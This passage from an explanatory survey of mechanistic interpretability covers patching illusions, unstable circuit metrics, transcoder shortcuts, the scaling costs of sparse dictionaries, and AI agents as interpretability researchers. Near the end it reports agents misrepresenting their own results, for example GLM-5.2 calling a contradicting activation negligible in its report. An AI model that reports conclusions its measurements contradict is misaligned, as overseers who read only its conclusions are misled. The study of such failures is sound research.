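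We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, but only along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), of which (2, 2, 0) lies along that direction. Adding this to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, as if the direction carried the input. But the patch produced the match by using the variation in $h_1$, which normally has no effect, to switch on $h_2$, which is normally unused.

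This can easily happen in an MLP block. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activation space have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal that indicates which name is repeated. They searched the MLP block of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found made no significant contribution to the task, and the residual stream after that layer, which has to carry the signal. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

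| What the researchers patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of the effect, and patching the entire block slightly helped the model. The researchers could even find a more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects.

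Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test can reject good explanations. They apply it to $h_3$ in the toy network. Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. But this result depends on the vector's length. When the vector is scaled to a length of 1, it raises the output to 5, and so does the remainder of the misleading direction, because the two remainders point the same way. The toy network is too small for the test to distinguish the two directions.

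Their other main objection is that the patch in GPT-2's MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider the patch's shift of nearly half the logit difference large for a single component, because several components usually contribute to an answer.

Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion" and consider such directions real facts about the network. That is reasonable if the claim is only that a direction can change the answer, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the model normally uses the direction to store the information. Makelov and colleagues connect such directions to fact editing, where researchers change a few weights to make a model say, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. These edits can work in layers that don't seem to store the fact, and a dormant path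 would explain why.

### Scores that depend on the method and the sample

The faithfulness score of a fixed circuit depends on how it is measured. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small originally scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured it again with small changes to the procedure. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, while ablating every token position instead of selected ones lowered it. Some versions of the procedure gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best represents the original hypothesis had a median well above 100%, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

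The score also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Averaging the ratios for each prompt gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, which gave the lower score for their circuit. The average also hid large differences between prompts, a few of which had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

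The circuit a search finds can change when researchers use different examples. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled the prompts for three standard tasks and reran the search each time. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. Two circuits with 100 connections each, 60 of them shared, have an index of 60 / 140, or about 0.43.

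Small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits. Some of this variation comes from the model itself. Even when the researchers measured each connection's effect exactly, instead of approximating it with gradients, the effect differed a lot from one sentence to the next. The gradient approximations added further noise, and the cutoff for including a connection can turn a small difference in scores into a different circuit.

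*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) offers a partial remedy for unstable circuits. Its method, CEAP, found circuits that were at least as stable under resampling as those from EAP-IG, a standard gradient method, and about as faithful. The paper also reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so it analyses each template separately. Some of the instability in earlier studies may therefore come from mixing prompts that the model handles differently.

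### Networks with a known algorithm

A wrong explanation is easier to detect when the correct one is already known. Tracr, a tool from 2023, provides models with known explanations by compiling short programs into the weights of small transformers. Miller and colleagues studied one such model, which outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x.

Earlier researchers had tested three search methods on this model, and none fully recovered the reference circuit, which was assumed to be correct. The results differed from the reference over one connection, which carries only the positions of the characters. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing this activation with one from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the model. The reference circuit included the connection because it was based on zero ablation, while the search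 methods used activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. Even when the program a model runs is known, the correct circuit depends on whether the task includes working out the positions.

A hand-built network also provides the clearest objection to cross-layer transcoders, the dictionaries behind many attribution graphs. Its four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, and it determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer compares the pairs, and the second combines the results:

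$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If $c$ and $d$ differ, either $g$ or $h$ is 1. The output $i$ is 1 only if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$.

Researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly with only eight working features, all in the first layer, which amounted to a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. A graph based on this transcoder would lead directly from the inputs to the answer. But in the original network, stopping $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ from reaching the second layer makes the answer always no.

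The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, while two features that each write to one layer have a total of 2. The penalty therefore increases less when an existing feature writes to another layer than when a separate feature activates there. A per-layer transcoder can't take the shortcut, because its features write only to their own layer.

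Researchers use the transcoder to learn how the original network computes its answer, and this network takes two steps, so the shortcut matters even though a single layer could compute the function. Another objection is that an unfaithful explanation matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which nobody had tested in this case. The two-step account does predict a surprising output for some new inputs. With $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the first layer gives $e = 3$, so $i = 2$, although $c$ and $d$ are equal. Someone who thought the network simply checked for two mismatched pairs would expect 0. The transcoder had learned from only 16 inputs, so it might get this wrong.

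How often this happens in language models is less certain. In Gemma-2-2B, graphs from a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the answer to features in the first two layers, while graphs from per-layer transcoders spread it evenly across the network. This difference would be expected if the cross-layer transcoder skips steps, but nobody knows the correct graph. The problem is not universal, since the Dallas graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku also came from a cross-layer transcoder and includes the step through Texas.

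### What is unique about a network

Another line of work looks for properties of a network that don't depend on the method used to find them. Features from sparse autoencoders don't qualify, because they can change with the random starting weights. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, treat the layers of a transformer as steps in time. They choose a list of functions $\Psi$ of the residual stream and describe how their values change from one layer to the next:

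$$\Psi(x_{\ell+1}) \approx A\,\Psi(x_\ell) + B\,u_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $u_\ell$ is what attention adds from other tokens. The matrix $A$ depends on the choice of coordinates, but its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged, do not. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

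describe the same process in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. They have no entry in common, but both have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5.

Dhor and Chen prove that one can recover these eigenvalues from data, a property they call spectral identifiability, with an error that halves when the number of samples quadruples. The estimates converged in all three models they tested, and at the predicted rate in Qwen3-8B-Base. The proof requires the chosen functions to form a closed set, meaning that their values at one layer, together with the attention input, determine their values at the next. Ordinary sparse autoencoders aren't trained to meet this condition. Adding a penalty for violating it brought the eigenvalues estimated from two halves of the data 41% closer together.

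But the eigenvalues don't reveal what the model is doing. Their associated directions predicted the effects of ablations on the indirect-object task better than random directions did, but worse than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. The method also classed two models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, as different. Dhor and Chen conclude that what can be uniquely identified is not the same as what people can read. For now, this kind of uniqueness can't settle which of two readable circuits is right.

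### Checks to ask for

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating explanations on five dimensions: how well importance scores match the measured effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable it is, whether the parts really cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the result. A reader of a published explanation can ask for the following:

1. **A precise claim.** "This direction can change the answer" needs less evidence than "the model uses this direction". For the stronger claim, the researchers should also patch the whole component and check that the effect doesn't come from a disconnected part.
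2. **Removal and isolation.** The behaviour should fail without the circuit and survive with the circuit alone. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.
3. **Baselines.** Their sufficiency score divides the circuit's performance by the full model's. On yes-or-no questions, a circuit that only guesses would score 0.5 against a perfect model. A comparison with random parts of the same size would expose this.
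4. **Side effects.** Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If an ablation has an effect of 3 on the target and 0.5 on each of two controls, its specificity is 3 / 4 = 0.75.
5. **Coverage and failures.** The researchers should report the share of inputs on which the circuit has a meaningful effect, and describe the inputs on which the explanation fails.
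6. **Stability.** The main finding should survive new samples, paraphrased prompts, different random seeds and another reasonable type of ablation.
7. **Predictions by people.** Some participants should see the explanation and others not, and both groups should predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. The explanation is useful to the extent that the first group does better.

Few studies are likely to pass every check, partly because running them all is expensive, especially the experiments with people. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that thresholds for a good score may be arbitrary and that a method can do well on one task and badly on another. A study that omits a check can still be useful if it limits its claim accordingly. For example, a study that doesn't test paraphrased prompts can claim only that its circuit explains the model's behaviour on the wording the researchers used.

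## What happens to cost and coverage as models grow?

Most of the explanations described so far concern short prompts, and many concern models far smaller than those companies now sell. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. To prevent this, explanations have to be affordable to compute, cover a large enough share of what the model does, be readable by people, and extend to the long outputs that models now produce. These goals can conflict. For instance, a larger dictionary covers more of the model but costs more to train and gives people more to read.

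### The cost of a dictionary

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues showed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could extract readable features from a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The share of dead features rose from 2% to 35% to 65%, so a 32-fold increase in size produced only about 11 times as many working features. A month later, Gao and colleagues published an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. They trained it on activations from 40 billion tokens, and it also covered a single layer. Anthropic did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some of its plots, so it is hard to compare the compute used for the SAEs with the compute used for the model.

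Google DeepMind (2024) reported that training Gemma Scope, its set of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, and that the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes (some 22 petabytes). Activations take up so much space because every token produces a vector at every layer. In Gemma-3-4B, 34 vectors of 2,560 numbers come to 174 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, or 174 terabytes for a billion tokens. Researchers also have to shuffle the activations, because Ameisen and colleagues found that training on unshuffled ones gave significantly worse dictionaries. Shuffling petabytes became a bottleneck for Anthropic's experiments, according to Strad, a blogger who summarised a discussion among its researchers.

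McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extended the work to the five Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*. These models have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team trained SAEs with up to about 256,000 features at every layer and up to 1 million at four layers. Google DeepMind (2025) puts the storage at about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much as the first set. The dictionaries, which include many variants, have over a trillion parameters in total, more than 20 times as many as the five models combined.

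Dictionaries that span many layers are harder to scale. A cross-layer transcoder needs separate output weights for each pair of layers where a feature can read from one and write to the other. A model with $L$ layers has

$$\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

such pairs, which is 210 for 20 layers and 1,830 for 60. McDougall and colleagues used software that skips inactive features, so that the number of calculations grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but they still had to store all the weights. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for their two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

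Ameisen and colleagues estimate how long it would take to train such a transcoder for two Gemma 2 models on one H100, a high-end graphics chip. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a transcoder with 2 million features would take about 210 hours. For the 9-billion-parameter model, one with 5 million features would take about 3,844 hours, or 18 times as long. The extra features and training text account for a factor of 7.5, and the larger model's additional layers and longer vectors presumably account for the rest.

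Methods that need less compute, such as the Jacobian lens and Cammarata's audits of single neurons, were applied in 2026 to models with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. Some of the year's new dictionaries were small because they were built to test an idea. For example, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) used 32,768 features for a model with 7 billion parameters.

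### Why rare concepts need larger dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, even in their largest SAE, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name streets in many of them. To look for a concept, they ran a prompt that named it and took the five most active features on the last token. The model then wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

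Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. Chemical elements, cities, animals and foods that the text mentioned often almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. In a dictionary with $N$ live features, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it occurred slightly less often than once in $N$ tokens. With 12 million live features, that threshold is around once in 12 million tokens. Finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features.

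SAEs can miss rare concepts because they have a limited number of features, and training favours those that reduce the average loss the most. A feature for a borough that appears once in a billion tokens improves the reconstruction of only that one token, so splitting a common concept into finer features may reduce the loss more. For example, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

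Training compute rises faster than the number of features, because it is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of tokens, and more features need more tokens. If each concept has to appear a fixed number of times in the training text, the number of tokens must grow in proportion to the number of features, and compute must grow with the square of the number of features. An SAE with a billion live features would have about 83 times as many as Claude's SAE and take about 7,000 times the compute. Gao and colleagues measured a slower increase for GPT-4, where the number of tokens needed for training to converge rose with the number of features to the power of 0.65. At that rate, the billion-feature SAE would take about 1,500 times the compute. But they point out that the number of tokens can't keep growing this slowly indefinitely, because each feature would eventually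 have almost no training examples.

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that the model had orders of magnitude more features than they had found. They expected that extracting all the features from every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model.

A concept without its own feature may still be represented in the reconstruction by a combination of other features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But a person reading the explanation has to notice the combination. It is also unclear whether a concept has to be common in the model's training text to get its own feature, or only in the SAE's, because the two were very similar in that study. If only the SAE's text matters, an auditor interested in rare diseases could train a small SAE on medical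 writing instead of a very large one on general text.

### How much the dictionaries leave out

The features of the three Claude SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations at one layer. This percentage doesn't measure how much the missing part affects the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. The predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A more common measure compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The same SAE scored 98.2% on this measure, but even a poor reconstruction scores well because zeroing the residual stream harms the predictions so badly.

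The best published comparison of transcoders that cover a whole model comes from Ameisen and colleagues. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had a normalised error of about 11.5%, where 0 would mean it imitated the MLP blocks perfectly. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, although it used more features in total and more per token. The table shows how the two runs differed.

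| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Training text | pretraining text only | pretraining and fine-tuning text |
| Sparsity penalty | same for all dictionary sizes | higher for larger dictionaries |
| Normalised error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

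A scaling law describes how the error changes as one quantity grows and the others stay fixed or change according to a rule. This comparison has only two models, one of undisclosed size, and nearly everything changed between them. Since using more features usually lowers the error, the result suggests that Haiku is harder to imitate, but we can't use it to predict how large the error would be for a model ten times as big. To measure that, researchers would have to train transcoders of several sizes on several models from one family, with the same text and the same number of active features.

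Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's design. With 32 features active per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and enlarging the dictionary reduced their error less. This is evidence that coverage becomes harder to achieve as models grow, but the study covered only one layer of each model.

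For a fixed model, larger dictionaries help. In both models Ameisen and colleagues studied, larger transcoders had lower errors and more interpretable features. The attribution graphs also captured more of the computation, but these gains shrank as the dictionaries grew.

### Larger models, small tasks

Circuit analysis reached large models quite early, but the tasks remained small. In 2022 Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, chooses between two names. A year later Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied an extension of distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to determine whether a price lay between two limits, and they found that the model does this with two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit.

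In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. The usual patching techniques still worked at that size, and the researchers identified a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that produce the letter of the answer. They examined how the model gets from the right answer to its letter, but not how it determines which answer is right. Some of the heads seemed to use the answer's position in the list, but replacing the usual letters with random ones showed that this was only part of the explanation.

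Later methods automated more of the search. According to the review of earlier work in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a method that learns which edges to keep was used on CodeLlama-13B in 2024. In 2026, Arora and colleagues automatically described circuits for questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the analysis on Qwen3 32B.

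| Model | Parameters | What the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Choosing one of two names |
| Alpaca | 7 billion | Whether a price is within a range |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | Giving the letter of a known answer |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | not public | Individual next tokens, with satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | Naming the capital of a state |

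Chinchilla has more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but in both models researchers were explaining the choice of a single token. Model size alone is therefore a poor measure of how far circuit analysis has scaled.

Using extracted features makes the search much larger. Two layers with 32,768 features each have over a billion possible connections, far too many to test one by one. In June 2026 Yin and colleagues proposed a method called CircuitLasso that needs no interventions. It runs the model once on each text, records the activations, and finds the connections that best predict the later features from the earlier ones:

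$$\min_A\; \lVert Z_j - A^{\top} Z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

Here $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ contain the feature activations at an earlier and a later layer, and $A$ contains the connection strengths. The second term is a penalty that sets most of the strengths to zero, and the remaining connections form the circuit.

The researchers first tested the method on the ordinary components of small transformers with known circuits. Over 17 tasks, its circuits averaged 3.16 wrong or missing connections, mostly missing ones, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG, a standard gradient method. It took 16 seconds per task, while EAP-IG took 49.

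The drawback of this saving is that the method detects only whether two features tend to be active together. In GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for words like "himself" to one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues consider this a spurious correlation, probably due to sentences that contain both kinds of words. An intervention could have shown whether one feature affects the other.

GPT-2 small is also the only model in which they traced features from layer to layer. Their test on Gemma-2-9B, the largest model in the study, used a single layer. They looked for the features that a classifier used to predict people's professions from short biographies, and removed those related to gender. CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select the features, while a method based on patching took 908. Its speed advantage grew with model size, from about 7 times as fast on a model with 70 million parameters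 to 8.5 times as fast on Gemma-2-9B. These figures exclude the time a person spent interpreting the 59 selected features.

### The effort of reading

A person can read 59 feature descriptions in an afternoon, but would need a century to label the 12 million live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, at one minute per feature and 2,000 working hours a year. Researchers therefore have language models write most of the labels, and these labels have the weaknesses described earlier.

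An attribution graph contains only the features that matter for one output, but even after pruning it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, according to Ameisen and colleagues. Sorting the nodes into groups takes so much time that Patel, Zhang and Hu had a language model do it for 1,000 graphs in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026).

The number of components to analyze also seems to grow with the model. Haiku's transcoder has more than two and a half times as many active features per token as the 18-layer model's, so a full graph of the same prompt starts with correspondingly more nodes. Some of that difference reflects how the transcoders were trained. The neuron counts by inneratom-ai don't depend on a trained dictionary, and they rose about 20-fold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest.

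The individual parts of larger models are not necessarily easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested this for image models in a psychophysics experiment, which measures people's perception under controlled conditions. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, and then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The study collected more than 120,000 responses for 767 units in nine models.

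Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret. None of the nine models did better than GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), which was almost ten years old, and the newest ones seemed to do worse. The researchers suggest that making modern models more accurate may have made them less interpretable.

Cammarata's result is more encouraging, because the last layer of his retrained InceptionV1 is almost entirely readable. He used a different network and a different standard of readability, so his result doesn't directly contradict the 2023 study. Giving participants that study's choice task with his network would show whether the two results conflict. The task measures only whether people can tell what activates a unit, not whether they can follow how the network reaches a decision.

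### Long prompts and long answers

The features in a standard dictionary are active at particular tokens, so every additional token adds nodes to the graph, and each new node can connect to many earlier ones. The table shows how fast the graph grows if each token has 235 active features, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The last column counts every pair of features, which is more than a real graph would contain.

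| Length in tokens | Active features | Pairs of features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,350 | 2.8 million |
| 1,000 | 235,000 | 28 billion |
| 16,384 | 3.9 million | 7.4 trillion |

Computing the full graph takes one backward pass through the model for each active feature. Longer text has more active features and makes each pass longer, so total compute grows at least with the square of the text's length. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues therefore start from the answer and repeatedly trace the inputs of whichever nodes seem to influence it most, stopping after a fixed number of nodes. This limits the compute, but anything beyond the cutoff counts as unexplained.

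*CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether model-written code is correct, used a 2-billion-parameter model, kept at most 8,192 features per graph, and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters (roughly 90 English words). *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* reports that computing one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100.

Reasoning models make this much harder, because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer. At 20 minutes per graph, tracing every token of a 16,384-token text would take one chip about seven and a half months. A graph for the final answer traces it back only to the tokens the model has read. A reasoning model wrote most of those tokens itself, so explaining why it wrote them requires further graphs.

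Researchers can reduce the work by tracing only some tokens. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in the model's written reasoning and builds a compact graph for each sentence. This approach may miss a decisive step at a token that wasn't selected.

Memory also limits coverage. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), which examines how written reasoning contributes to an answer, allowed models up to 16,384 tokens in total. For most of its models, it measured influence only on reasoning texts that improved the model's performance and did not exhaust the computer's memory. The memory condition probably favours shorter texts, so the findings may not hold for the longest reasoning, where an explanation would be most useful.

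SAE dictionaries may also be poorly suited to long texts. Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs on passages of only 64 tokens, so the training data could not have included features for anything the model had worked out thousands of tokens earlier.

Der and colleagues try to avoid growth with length by describing a whole turn of a conversation at once. They average the activations over all the tokens in a turn,

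$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

and train an SAE on the averages. Details that change from token to token largely cancel out, while properties of the whole turn, such as its topic or tone, remain. In their Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a turn has about 128 active features regardless of its length. An ordinary SAE with 128 features per token would produce about 45,000 activations for one 351-token reply in the study.

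The averaged features can also reveal things that features for single tokens miss. One reply stated that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the ordinary SAE's top features only indicated that the text was about digits and numbers. (The researchers picked this example because it showed a clear contrast.)

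However, the averages contain almost no information about individual tokens. The averaged SAE reconstructed single-token activations with an error of 1.8, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary SAE and 1 for an SAE that always outputs zero. The averaged features alone would therefore be of little use for explaining a decision that depends on one word in a long message. A combined SAE that learns both kinds of features came close to each specialised SAE on its own task, with errors of 0.12 for turns and 0.17 for tokens.

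### Experts and agents

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to explain because a full explanation also has to cover why the router sent a token to particular experts. Researchers could hold the router's choices fixed, as they do with attention patterns, but the graph would then leave out that part of the decision. Changing a feature can also make the router choose different experts, and gradient-based estimates work poorly for such sudden changes. Training a separate dictionary for each expert takes more text, because each expert receives only a fraction of the tokens. That fraction is a sixteenth if the router spreads tokens evenly and sends each one to 8 of 128 experts.

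An agent's decision may result from hundreds of model calls, during which it reads files and web pages, writes notes, runs programs and responds to the results. An attribution graph could in principle show why the agent chose a particular word in a command, but the agent may have issued the command because of a plan it wrote an hour earlier or a document it misread. Someone would have to find that earlier step before tracing the computation behind it.

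The activations needed to explain a model's decisions take up a lot of space, but it is possible to store them. For a model the size of Gemma-3-4B, the residual stream for 16,384 tokens takes up about 2.9 gigabytes. Anyone with the exact text and the same weights can also recompute the activations later. But agents often replace old messages with summaries to save space, and if nobody has kept the original text, the activations can't be recomputed.

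## Can AI agents or sparser networks make large models explainable?

Storing a model's activations is of little use if nobody has time to study them, so some researchers have AI agents do the analysis. Agents can work on existing models, but someone has to check their findings. Other researchers train networks that are easier to analyse because they have fewer connections, fewer active neurons or built-in concepts. These networks have cleaner circuits, but they are not the models most people use.

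### How an agent tests an explanation

A language model that labels a feature usually reads some texts that activate it and writes one description. An agent can also test the description and revise it. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the description is right, and 12 similar prompts that should not. The agent measures the feature's activation on all 24, scores the description and writes a new one to address the failures.

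One feature's first label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. After testing, the agent concluded that the feature responds to informal French in texts about these topics. If a feature is active on a technical complaint in French but inactive on the same complaint in English, a label that mentions only troubleshooting must be wrong or incomplete.

A revised label ranked above the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, and for 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. But each original label competed with as many as four revisions, so a revision would come first up to 80% of the time even if all the labels were equally good. The ranking also didn't include interventions by default, so it mainly tested how well a label describes what activates a feature, not what the feature does.

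Interventions are a fixed part of HyVE, an agent that Khan, Kohli and colleagues present in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). HyVE receives a circuit that researchers have already located and explains one component at a time:

1. It runs the model on examples and records attention patterns and activations.
2. It proposes what the component does.
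3. It writes and runs code for an intervention that could refute the proposal. If the result does refute it, the agent returns to step 2, for up to three proposals in total.

One small transformer computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x". The agent noticed that the output of the first MLP block had a different size for "x" than for other tokens, and proposed that the block detects "x". To test this, it planned to swap the block's activations between "x" and other tokens. If the proposal is right, the swap should make the model count the wrong tokens.

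Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers that run known programs, and on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. The table gives the results for three of the language models they used as the agent.

| Model | Soundness of test plans (0–2) | Code that ran without error | Small circuits: task identified | Llama circuit: components explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
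| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 83% | 1 of 10 |

All three models nearly always made proposals that followed from what they had observed, and most failures came later, in testing. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed. Gemini did best on the small circuits and by far the worst on the real one, where it often treated a component as a cause of the answer because a lens could decode the answer from it.

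The researchers also gave 31 of the small circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same language model (77%), but ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from sample inputs and outputs without loading the network. A score for the final answer doesn't show whether an explanation was tested or guessed.

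### False explanations and how to catch them

An agent may also know the answer in advance. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 repeat six published circuit analyses. Its explanations agreed fairly well with the human ones, but no better than those the same model gave in a single answer based on a fixed set of experimental results. When the researchers simply asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, it listed specific attention heads and their roles from memory.

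Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence by mixing the experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. With less scrambling, its accuracy hardly changed, either because it remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern.

The human explanations were not always right either. Earlier researchers had described one head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's behaviour. By this measure, the agent's groups of heads were better than random groups but on average worse than the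 human ones. The check can show that two heads belong in the same group, but not that the description of their job is correct.

Newer models still misinterpret the results of their own experiments. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) asked ten agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts among 131,072 features in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents could write texts and measure activations. The benchmark then tested the chosen features on texts the agents had not seen and used the features to steer the model. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for features selected by experts. The best agents came close to the experts at separating texts with the concept from texts without it (92.9 against 98.9), but their features steered the model much less well (31.5 against 57.8).

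Part of the overall gap depends on how the features were scored. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature for Portuguese perfectly separated Portuguese texts from the others and steered the model slightly better than the experts' feature. It lost most of its points for prominence because many other features were more active on the same texts.

An agent can use a control to expose a false explanation, but it can also ignore the result. While looking for a "cat" feature, Claude Opus 5 found one with an activation of 33 on sentences about cats. It then tested the feature on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which gave activations of 44 and 25. The feature was detecting the letters "cat", so Opus 5 rejected it. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Opus 5 tested the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but chose a feature that was more active on the English version (4.5) than on the Portuguese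 one (3.8). GLM-5.2, another agent, chose a feature for clinical symptoms that had an activation of 70 on a medical history without any symptoms, and dismissed this in its report as negligible.

In the last two cases, someone who read only the agent's conclusion would probably have believed it. The recorded measurements contradict it, and a simple program could have checked the conclusion against them. Agents should therefore report every test and its result, including tests that failed to run.

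### Training with most weights set to zero

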